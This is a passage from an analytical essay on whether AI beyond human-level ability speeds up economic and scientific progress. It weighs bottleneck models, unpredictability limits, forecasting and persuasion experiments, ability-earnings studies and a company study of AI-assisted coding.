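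Jones's corollaries give the same result. For θ = −1, his general limit on the speedup is 1/(1 − s)², where s is machines' share of spending. When costs are equal, this share equals machines' share of tasks, so shares of one half and nine tenths again give 4 and 100. His examples start from a share of one third, because labour accounts for about two thirds of spending on research and development. Unlimited machine intelligence would then make progress only 2.25 times as fast. A factor of 1.5 would come from machine work being free and unlimited, and another factor of 1.5 from spending the machine budget on researchers instead.

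Jones also reports a 225-fold acceleration when machines with unlimited intelligence take over 90 per cent of the tasks people now do. This figure is higher than 100 because machines in his example already do half of all tasks, so people would keep only 5 per cent of the total. If machines and people started with equal costs, the speed-up would be 1/0.05², or 400 times. But the machines already work at a quarter of the human cost, which makes research 1.78 times as fast as it would be at equal costs. Dividing 400 by 1.78 gives 225.

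For small improvements, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence equals machines' share of spending. If that share is one third, machines that are 3 per cent better speed up progress by about 1 per cent. The elasticity can't exceed 1, because machines can't account for more than the whole budget, so progress can at most keep pace with machine intelligence. As machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend less and less on their part of the work, so their share of spending falls and progress approaches a ceiling.

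Even 2.25 may be too high, because research machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as computers. If AI does only half of the tasks that do not use labour, and the other equipment stays the same, unlimited intelligence raises the rate of progress by 44 per cent. Jones adds that a second bottleneck can occur in the wider economy, where fast progress in software does little if construction and health care improve slowly, because people need all three.

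These limits depend more on how many tasks machines can do than on how well they do them. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it brings a tenfold acceleration. On his usual assumptions, AI that does half of the tasks people now do falls just short of that, with a maximum of 9 times, however capable it is. If AI does 80 per cent of those tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to meet his standard. He therefore expects the largest accelerations in fields such as pure mathematics, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Smaller accelerations could still matter a great deal. By his estimate, if annual growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, people would be about fifty times richer in 150 years than they are now.

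Those figures describe the initial acceleration, some of which later disappears if discoveries become harder as a field advances. But Jones holds the research budget fixed, and progress in the model is proportional to that budget. If AI made a society ten times richer, that society could spend ten times as much on research and, at unchanged prices, get ten times the progress.

### Amodei's limiting factors

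Amodei expects intelligence to get around some of the five limiting factors on his list much more than others.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and each experiment may depend on the result of the last. A more intelligent researcher can partly get around this by choosing experiments better, running many projects in parallel, and developing laboratory methods that replace slow tests on live animals. A shortage of data can also be partly fixed, for example by building a larger particle accelerator. In biology, Amodei thinks the problem is mostly the quality of the data, because many measurements are too noisy to isolate the effect that matters.

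He is less hopeful about intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a vast increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

The remaining factor is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the conduct of governments. Amodei thinks AI could help improve clinical trials or make some of them less necessary. Much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, so better drugs would pass faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. But he also says that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked.

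Combining these judgements, he expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that period, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. This makes sense if the main limit is how long experiments take. Suppose a treatment requires six four-month experiments that must be done one after another. Developing it takes at least two years, but with enough laboratories, a thousand teams could each develop a different treatment in that time.

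Amodei's tenfold acceleration is also the standard that Jones sets for transformative AI, so on Jones's assumptions AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks biologists now do. Amodei expects more than that, imagining AI that designs nearly all of the work and tells people or laboratory robots which experiments to run. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* thinks even Amodei is too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is a fair challenge to the tenfold figure, but it doesn't show that ways around the bottlenecks exist or how long finding them would take.

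### Whether the inputs are complements

The gains from intelligence have a ceiling only if ρ, or Jones's θ, stays negative even when intelligence becomes extremely abundant. The evidence comes from much smaller changes. Kording and Marinescu's elasticity describes ordinary manufacturers choosing between workers and machines. Jones takes θ to be about −1 in a typical research field, based on an earlier study of how differences between team members affect results. That study varied the people, not the machines.

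Jones also argues that even a very large improvement in one task can leave overall progress slow. His computer finishes in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. If tasks could easily replace one another, such a large improvement in one important task should have transformed the field. Telescopes and microscopes have likewise improved on human senses by huge factors while other steps in research stayed slow.

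This is good evidence that tasks are complements within a given research method, but weaker evidence about machines that can change the method. A computer that inverts matrices cannot identify a different experiment that would make the matrix unnecessary, but a more general system might. Engineers already reduce physical inputs on a small scale when they test a car's design in simulation and crash fewer prototypes, or design a bridge that carries the same load with less steel. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, making the two sectors easier to substitute for each other.

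Such substitution has limits, because a simulated car can't carry passengers. The savings from intelligence depend on which physical inputs are fixed. If the haulage company must keep the same hundred lorries, it can gain at most 43 per cent. The limit is much higher if only its total weight of metal and its energy supply are fixed, because it can then replace the lorries with lighter ones. The complementarity premise is therefore strongest over short periods, when people have to work with the equipment they already own.

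### Building more physical capital

Körding and Marinescu treat physical inputs as nearly stationary because AI grows so much faster. In the United States, capital input grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, and the population grows by less than 1 per cent a year. The price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but it is now falling more slowly. In a shorter article for the publication Transformer, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu allow for slow growth in physical capacity and conclude that this would slow overall growth.

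The ceiling in their equation is proportional to P. In the example with τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2 when P is 1. Ten years later, it is about 2.8 if P grows by 3.4 per cent a year, or 64 if P doubles every two years.

A reader of the Transformer article objected that intelligence could design robots and factories to make them, which would then build more of themselves. Another reader, commenting on Kording's blog post, suggested that robots today may lack intelligence more than good hardware. If so, better AI would speed up the physical sector almost as much as the intelligence sector, and holding P fixed while I grows would be wrong.

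More buildings and machines would not be enough unless machines also replaced workers. In the baseline economy, unlimited physical capital with the same number of physical workers would raise P only about fivefold, because workers would become the bottleneck. Kording and Marinescu assume in their model that replacing workers is unprofitable, and say they would redraw the boundary between the sectors if robots became cheap enough. One sector would then contain everything that machines do and the other whatever still needed people. They consider complete replacement unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so.

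*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines replaced all labour. Suppose a group of mines, power stations and factories worth $100 million could produce $60 million of new ones a year, after replacing whatever wore out. If the new ones all went straight to work, the group would double in just over a year. The series applies this reasoning to 398 sectors of the American economy, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. It assumes no new technology apart from the automation itself. The table adds costs one at a time and assumes that factories run around the clock, with normal pauses for maintenance.

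| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| None; labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The second row assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000, although current ones cost in the low hundreds of thousands. At $30 an hour, a robot working almost continuously would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Like Besiroglu's calculation for chips, this assumes that wages don't fall much, but the growth rate depends very little on the payback time. Even if robots cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing power, an economy running its plants as it does now would double in about two years.

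Construction time matters less than one might expect. Körding and Marinescu note that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average delay between spending and completion is about half that. In the posts' calculations, a one-year delay for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60, before counting the other costs. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months, and the fastest take 6 to 9. Epoch AI also finds that wartime demand has made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast in the most comparable cases. At such rates, output of established kinds of robot would double every 10 to 16 months, though this applies only to robot production, not the whole economy.

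Energy is a more serious obstacle. Building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy running on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79, again before counting the other costs. In an interview about the series, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, its author argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, but he also discusses thermodynamic limits on the speed of physical growth. Land and sunlight are also finite, so P would eventually reach its own ceiling.

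The weakest part of the calculation is its starting assumption that machines can already do all physical and mental work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* defends this by arguing that AI able to do people's mental work could also do their physical work, because the machinery it would need is relatively easy to build. Its growth estimate also comes to about one doubling a year, but it uses the same kind of tables, so it is not independent support. Today's economy could not start growing at that rate immediately. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of it and would first have to reach 17 per cent, and the posts estimate that such a shift would take several years.

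Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect large gains from AI directing human workers, even before robots take over. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, they estimate that physical output would double because workers become more productive, triple because organisations are better run, and double again because more people do manual work, for a total increase of roughly ten times. Leaving out the extra workers, better direction accounts for about six times. That is far more than the haulage company gained from perfect planning, and it implies that most existing workplaces waste most of their capacity. Davidson and Hadshar are uncertain how large these gains would be.

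Physical inputs probably limit what intelligence can add over a year or two. Over decades, they limit it only if machines remain unable to replace physical labour, or if societies decide not to let them. But rapid physical growth does not by itself make superhuman ability more valuable. In the example with τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, suppose P grows to 32 and copies of a system with human ability multiply at the same rate, so that I is also 32. Output is then 32, and unlimited intelligence would raise it to 64, the same doubling that was available when both were 1. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* also requires only that machines match people.

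Superhuman ability would add much more if it improved the machines that make other machines. A design that needed half as much equipment for the same output would at least double the growth rate. At a rate of 0.6 a year, an economy becomes about 20 times larger in five years, and at 1.2 it becomes about 400 times larger.

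## Unpredictability as a limit on what intelligence adds

Some problems have a best possible strategy, and anyone who has found it gains nothing from being more intelligent. Suppose one player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,000, and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Guessing one number at a time takes about 500 questions on average. A child who knows to halve the range with each question needs at most ten, and a superintelligence could not guarantee finding the number in fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 numbers.

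François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, suggested in March 2026 that intelligence itself has a limit of this kind. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", as quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion in July 2026.

### Chollet's conversion ratio

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the software developer Alex Towell takes the ratio to mean how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. A learner that needs ten examples to grasp a rule has a better ratio than one that needs a thousand. The theoretical optimum is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer can run it in full.

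Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it. He accepts that individual people still fall a little short of the optimum, and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools. In 2017, Chollet had argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was impossible. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

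A bound plausibly exists, at least for a well-defined task like the number game, but it is harder to show that people are near it. Towell cites ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to measure how well solvers generalise from a few examples. People score about 85 per cent, and for years AI systems did much worse. But in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's model on the original version. This proves that 85 per cent was not the maximum, but it doesn't prove that AI systems have a better conversion ratio, because they learn from far more data than any person sees.

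### Irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who developed the "AI as Normal Technology" framework, make a similar claim about particular tasks. They think AI can go far beyond human performance in only a few real tasks, such as chess, because few have such severe human limitations. In many others, they expect a high irreducible error and believe that people are already close to the limit. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, gives examples of three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and limits on knowledge in medical research. More computing power can improve chess play, but it can't replace medical trials that haven't been run.

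Irreducible error is the error that remains in the best possible prediction from the information available. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts heads will be right on 60 per cent of flips in the long run, and no predictor can do better without knowing more about each flip. Someone who instead predicts heads at random on 60 per cent of flips and tails on the rest will be right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

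Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a common way to score them is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If q is the probability that a forecaster gives for heads, the average score on this coin is

0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and says 50 per cent scores 0.25, a perfect one who says 60 per cent scores 0.24, and an overconfident one who says 90 per cent scores 0.33. Greater ability can therefore improve a poor forecaster's score a good deal but add almost nothing above a modest level.

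The limit of 0.24 applies only to a forecaster who sees nothing but past results. A camera that recorded the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might allow much better predictions. A more intelligent forecaster could think of installing the camera, so intelligence sometimes lowers the limit by working out what to measure.

It is also hard to tell from people's results how close they are to the limit. Suppose experts average 0.15 on a large set of political questions. The irreducible part could be 0.14, which would make them nearly perfect, or 0.05, which would mean that most of their error comes from patterns they missed. The clearest evidence of room for improvement would be another forecaster who does much better with the same information.

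### Chaos

Prediction fails in some systems even though nothing in them is random. In the chaotic systems that Amodei mentions, small measurement errors lead to growing errors in the forecast. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees. If the first measurement is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the error reaches 6.4 degrees after six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. The table shows how long the forecast would last with more accurate thermometers.

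| Error in the first measurement (degrees) | Days before the forecast becomes useless |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0 |
| 0.01 | 18.6 |
| 0.001 | 25.3 |
| 0.0001 | 31.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by about 6.6 days, because a tenfold increase in error takes about 3.3 doublings. Forecasting a year further ahead would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate. The example assumes that the forecaster knows the system's laws perfectly, so a superintelligence with the same thermometers would do no better. If people had the laws slightly wrong, it could forecast some days further ahead by correcting them, but no further than the figures in the table.

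Chaos limits forecasts of a system's exact state, which people often don't need. A farmer can know that March is usually wetter than July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next March. Controlling a system doesn't require a long forecast either. If an operator measures the example system to within 0.1 degrees and corrects it every two days, the error grows to only 0.2 degrees between corrections. A reader of Noahpinion points out that engineers already control most machines this way, using simple rules that respond quickly to deviations, and adds that AI has helped in a few cases, such as fusion reactors, but that the benefits seem marginal. If that is right, operators often need little intelligence to control systems they cannot predict.

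Unpredictability affects some ordinary work much more than others. Clifford Sosin, quoted by Noahpinion, argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. He thinks it can do this extremely well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where solutions are easy to check, but does badly in complex systems, where new facts come only from contact with reality. A bookkeeper's errors are therefore mostly reducible, so the case that a less intelligent system is good enough for bookkeeping has to rest on how much ability the task requires. Irreducible error matters more to a shop manager ordering stock or a bank deciding which small businesses will repay their loans.

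### Whether people are near the limit

A year before Chollet's posts, Smith suggested that people may be close to the theoretical maximum in a few narrow skills, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements from them. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person if asked where to have lunch. AI might surpass Tao in mathematics and still never choose restaurants much better than a thoughtful person. This idea is more plausible than a single bound on all intelligence, but less useful to the sufficiency claim, because people who are near the limit in one skill may be far from it in another. Someone would have to make the case task by task.

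Towell argues that people are near-optimal only for the problems their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of about seven companions or planning about seven steps with a tool. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is best on all possible problems. The theorem is weak support for his argument because it also applies to machines, and nobody needs a machine that is good at every possible problem.

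His objection to Chollet's point about external tools is better. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person reading it can still consider only about seven at a time, and some patterns can't be seen that way. Suppose a pump fails whenever an odd number of its three valves are open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the others. An engineer who checks all three valves can predict every failure, but one who checks only two can do no better than a coin toss and might decide that the failures are random. With hundreds of valves interacting in less regular ways, an engineer could mistake a predictable failure for irreducible error. Engineers could run a program that searches for such patterns, but if it found one that nobody could follow, the program would be supplying the ability they lacked.

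Towell's real example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from the thousands of interactions between its parts. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, puts human accuracy at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold, which reached about 90. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers, so a shortage of tools or time does not explain the gap. The reply adds that AI systems now produce mathematical proofs that had eluded people for years.

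These cases show that human performance isn't always near the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such exceptions. Chance plays little part in the shape of most proteins and none in a proof, so a better method had plenty of reducible error to remove, while there may be much less in predicting elections.

### Smith's three replies

Smith accepts that Chollet could be right about individual intelligence and still expects AI to raise productivity greatly, for three reasons.

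One advantage of machine intelligence is that it can be copied. The birth rate limits the number of human minds, but a company can build more data centres and run more agents. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. A data centre the size of a football field could also control a robot the size of an ant, which no human brain can do. All of this increases the quantity of intelligence, so it is compatible with the sufficiency claim.

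Smith's next reason is tacit knowledge, the skills people use but cannot write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain how the company makes them so smooth, because the method is countless small tricks spread across many employees. Rare-earth refining in China depends on similar tricks, built up over four decades. Smith imagines an American refinery where workers wear recording glasses and gloves, sensors monitor the plant, and an AI system suggests small changes to try.

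If such a system only helped weaker companies catch up, it would spread the best human practice without exceeding it. Smith also expects it to improve the leading companies' methods, perhaps several times faster than those companies can now. That would count against the sufficiency claim, since glassmaking and refining are ordinary work. Smith says the improvement would come from handling large amounts of data quickly rather than from raw intelligence, but a system that finds a better process than any team of engineers could has solved a harder problem. The reader who raised control theory hopes AI can help with tacit knowledge but calls the idea speculative.

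Smith's last reason is "cloud laws", his term for regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain, but not so complex as to be chaotic. His main evidence is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules of human communication and made little progress, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone fully understanding how. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might follow cloud laws too.

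Smith disagrees with Chollet most directly here. If cloud laws are common, much of what people take to be irreducible error is like the pump's failures, which seem random only to someone who can't consider enough variables together. Smith again attributes the advantage to computer-like memory. But if a machine could predict turbulence and no group of people could, the machine would have a higher level of ability, whatever the source of its advantage. Language is also a favourable case for his argument, because people already used its regularities fluently before any machine did. AlphaFold is closer to the kind of example he needs, but nobody yet knows how many other fields are like protein structure prediction.

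### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by naming two areas, forecasting and persuasion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reproduces their predictions in full. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools.

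The fairest test so far comes from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments. Between January and April 2026 it put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and the best AI forecasting bots, and combined each side's answers into a team forecast. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could easily be luck. In the comparable test in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

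This result is consistent with the prediction, because the bots did not outperform the team of trained professionals. However, only some of the questions were geopolitical, and one was about how many cars Tesla would deliver. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher in total than any bot.

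The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and AI, asks about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the most recent Cup that Astral Codex Ten reports, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. During the summer 2026 Cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning it and a 95 per cent chance of winning a Cup before 2030.

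A bot's victory in one Cup would not contradict the prediction. The Cup ranks individual entrants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. Luck also has a large effect over fifty questions. If ten people and ten bots of equal ability entered, a bot would win half the time. Repeated victories by bots over teams of professionals, on geopolitical questions and by a clear margin, would be much stronger evidence against it.

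Other comparisons are less reliable. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the AI vendor Lightning Rod, describes the July 2026 rankings on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, were still first, but the leading AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the human forecasts were made in 2024 on a different set of questions. Some research papers claim that AI already equals superforecasters, but they test it on events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these results as suspect because information about the outcome can leak into the test. In one of these papers, the AI's Brier score on 177 questions was 0.0934, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The AI's score included a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to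 the crowd. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

Future results will be more informative than the present near-tie. Astral Codex Ten estimates that in mid-2026 the best AI systems were about five points behind the top professionals on a Metaculus scale and gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would catch up in about six months. If they then stopped improving, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look much stronger. If they went well past the best people, that would show that much of the remaining error in human forecasts was reducible. A small lead would be harder to interpret, because there is no agreed threshold for "meaningfully" better, and even a slight edge can be worth a lot to someone who bets against rivals.

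AI forecasters could change ordinary decisions even if they are no better than people, because they are cheap. One AI system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7 per cent chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A second system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of human superforecasters for such a question can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

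### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI system, and weren't told which they were talking to.

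The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Coaching 43 of the debaters on how the AI had beaten them narrowed the gap slightly.

These experiments measured opinions, so they do not test a prediction about actions. The fourth experiment measured an action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

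Donating a few pence costs the donor something, but it is hardly an act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already falsifying their prediction, and cites suicides that have been linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases involve the gravest harm, but they include no comparison with a trained human persuader, and a link does not establish what caused a death. The prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it therefore remains untested.

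Their reason for making it has held up less well. They said human performance at persuasion is essentially near the limit, but in text conversations with strangers it evidently was not. They could reply that the AI won on speed, where they already accept that humans are limited. The AI wrote messages averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

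Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave no more from a new bonus than those who had talked to canvassers.

A charity would care more about the 21 pence than about whether the machine argued better or only typed faster. The distinction matters for the sufficiency claim because faster typing is a gain in quantity, and the experiment with slower AI suggests that quantity explains most of the advantage in changing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues did not repeat the donation experiment with a slowed-down AI, so the advantage there could have a different cause.

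## What the evidence on returns to ability shows

Hackenburg and colleagues could slow their AI down to separate the effect of its speed from that of its skill. Studies of careers, research budgets and company accounts have no such control, but they cover far more of the economy than studies of text conversations with strangers.

### Pay and ability

If ability beyond a modest level added nothing to ordinary work, very able people should earn little more than fairly able ones. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found what looks like this pattern when they compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on a military conscription test with their later pay. Ability and pay rose together over most of the range, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about one man in six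 exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

The study's coverage was unusually good. According to a passage quoted in washparkprophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), at least 90 per cent of men in each annual cohort took the test, at age 18 or 19, and the pay data cover 11 years around age 40. The University of Amsterdam (2023) reported that the researchers think luck and social background probably matter a great deal at the top. It also noted that the study covers only men in Sweden and measures only cognitive skills.

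The sufficiency claim is about what greater ability adds, but the Swedish study measures how able high earners are, which can give a very different impression. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are brilliant. Each has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners, and everyone else has a chance of about 0.9 per cent. Brilliance raises a person's chances elevenfold, but 90 of the 100 top earners are still not brilliant, and the group's average score is unremarkable.

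In the preliminary draft *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) studied 336,000 Finnish conscripts with a test score and 11 years of earnings, and found no plateau in average ability as earnings rose or in average earnings as ability rose. The top 1 per cent of earners scored, on average, at the 80th percentile of the test. That was 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who scored only 8 percentiles above men at the 80th. Average earnings also rose with ability at every percentile, and faster near the top. The Finnish data should, if anything, hide such a pattern, because the statistics office replaces each wage in the top 1 per cent with the median of that group.

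Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then compared Finland with Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), describes nearly the same pattern in both, with the steepest slope at the top. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the highest earners had the lowest scores. This suggests that a fairly high score is nearly necessary for very high pay but far from sufficient.

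Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. The results from the three countries are still fairly close, since the highest earners in each average only about one standard deviation above an ordinary earner in ability. They differ on whether ability keeps rising over the top tenth of the pay scale. The Swedish test reports only nine possible scores, and on a standard scale of that kind the top score covers everyone in the best 4 per cent, so the test can't distinguish between people within that group. But coarse scoring probably didn't create the plateau, because Terviö got the same Finnish curve with much finer scores.

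Even the Finnish result is only indirect evidence against the sufficiency claim. Able people often earn more because they move to different jobs. If a gifted bookkeeper becomes a finance director, her pay reflects the value of her ability in the new job, not whether she would have kept the books any better than her replacement does.

### Achievement within the top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows people who scored in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning as young adolescents. It avoids the problem of coarse scores because its test was hard enough to rank them against one another. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that the top quarter of this group were much more likely than the bottom quarter to reach rare achievements, such as earning a patent or having an income in the top 5 per cent by their mid-thirties. Similar differences remained after researchers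 accounted for education level and the calibre of the universities attended.

Lubinski and Kell (2018) conclude that there is no level beyond which more ability stops mattering. They add that detecting this requires a test that separates people within the top 1 per cent, a range of rare achievements to count, and a large sample. If 5 of 100 people in one group earned a patent and 10 of 100 in another, for example, the difference could easily be chance, but the same rates among thousands of people would be convincing.

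Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, found that people's level of ability predicted how much they achieved, while their balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicted the field they achieved it in. Considering vocational interests as well as ability improved predictions of what people chose to study and do.

These findings rule out a general threshold near the 99th percentile. Terviö cites a similar pattern in Finland, where about 7 per cent of men with the highest spatial score became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. The patent findings are weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, because a patent is by definition something new. High income is closer to ordinary work, but it has the same problem as the bookkeeper's promotion.

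These studies cover only humans, so they can't show whether returns keep rising beyond the human range or flatten just above it. They do weaken one argument for the sufficiency claim. It would be reasonable to guess that superhuman ability adds little if returns had already disappeared among the most able people, but outside Sweden there is no sign that they had. Slow adoption is also unlikely to explain any plateau in such data, because employers have had a very long time to learn how to use clever people.

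### A growing research workforce

Research seems to offer a direct test of diminishing returns, because societies have put far more brainpower into it over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with its results across several industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, which they measure as the growth rate per researcher, fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

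Output per researcher can rise in absolute terms despite this decline. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it rises about a millionfold in forty years, and so does the number that each new doubling adds. Even with 18 times as many researchers, that is more than 50,000 times as many added transistors per researcher. Diminishing returns here means that a given percentage improvement takes more and more people.

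Adding researchers increases the quantity of intelligence. The eighteenfold increase came from hiring more people of roughly the same kind, and no laboratory could hire someone far more able than any human. Bloom and colleagues also measure effort by dividing research spending by the typical wage of skilled workers. A laboratory that pays one exceptional researcher three times the typical wage therefore counts the same as one that hires three ordinary researchers, so the figures can't show which did better.

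Research productivity can fall even when the return to ability is very high. Two explanations fit the eighteenfold figure. The remaining problems in chip design may be like the fraud that a thousand competent accountants missed, in which case extra researchers of ordinary ability would achieve little and a more able system would achieve a great deal. The difficulty may instead be that each new generation of chips needs longer experiments and more expensive factories, which would hold back a more able system as much as anyone else.

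### Companies that use AI

When AI does less for a company than it hoped, there are several possible reasons. Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff an AI system and they settle only 5 per cent more claims. The work may be saturated, so that a better system would add almost nothing. The staff may not yet know how to use the system, in which case results will improve as they gain experience with the same model. Or the system may make too many mistakes to handle a claim alone, in which case results will improve when a better model arrives, even if nobody changes how they work. Telling these explanations apart takes data on both the staff's experience and the model they use.

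The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), comes close to having both. It followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for colleagues to check before it joins the product. The company put no limit on how much AI its developers could use, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for the industry.

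| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

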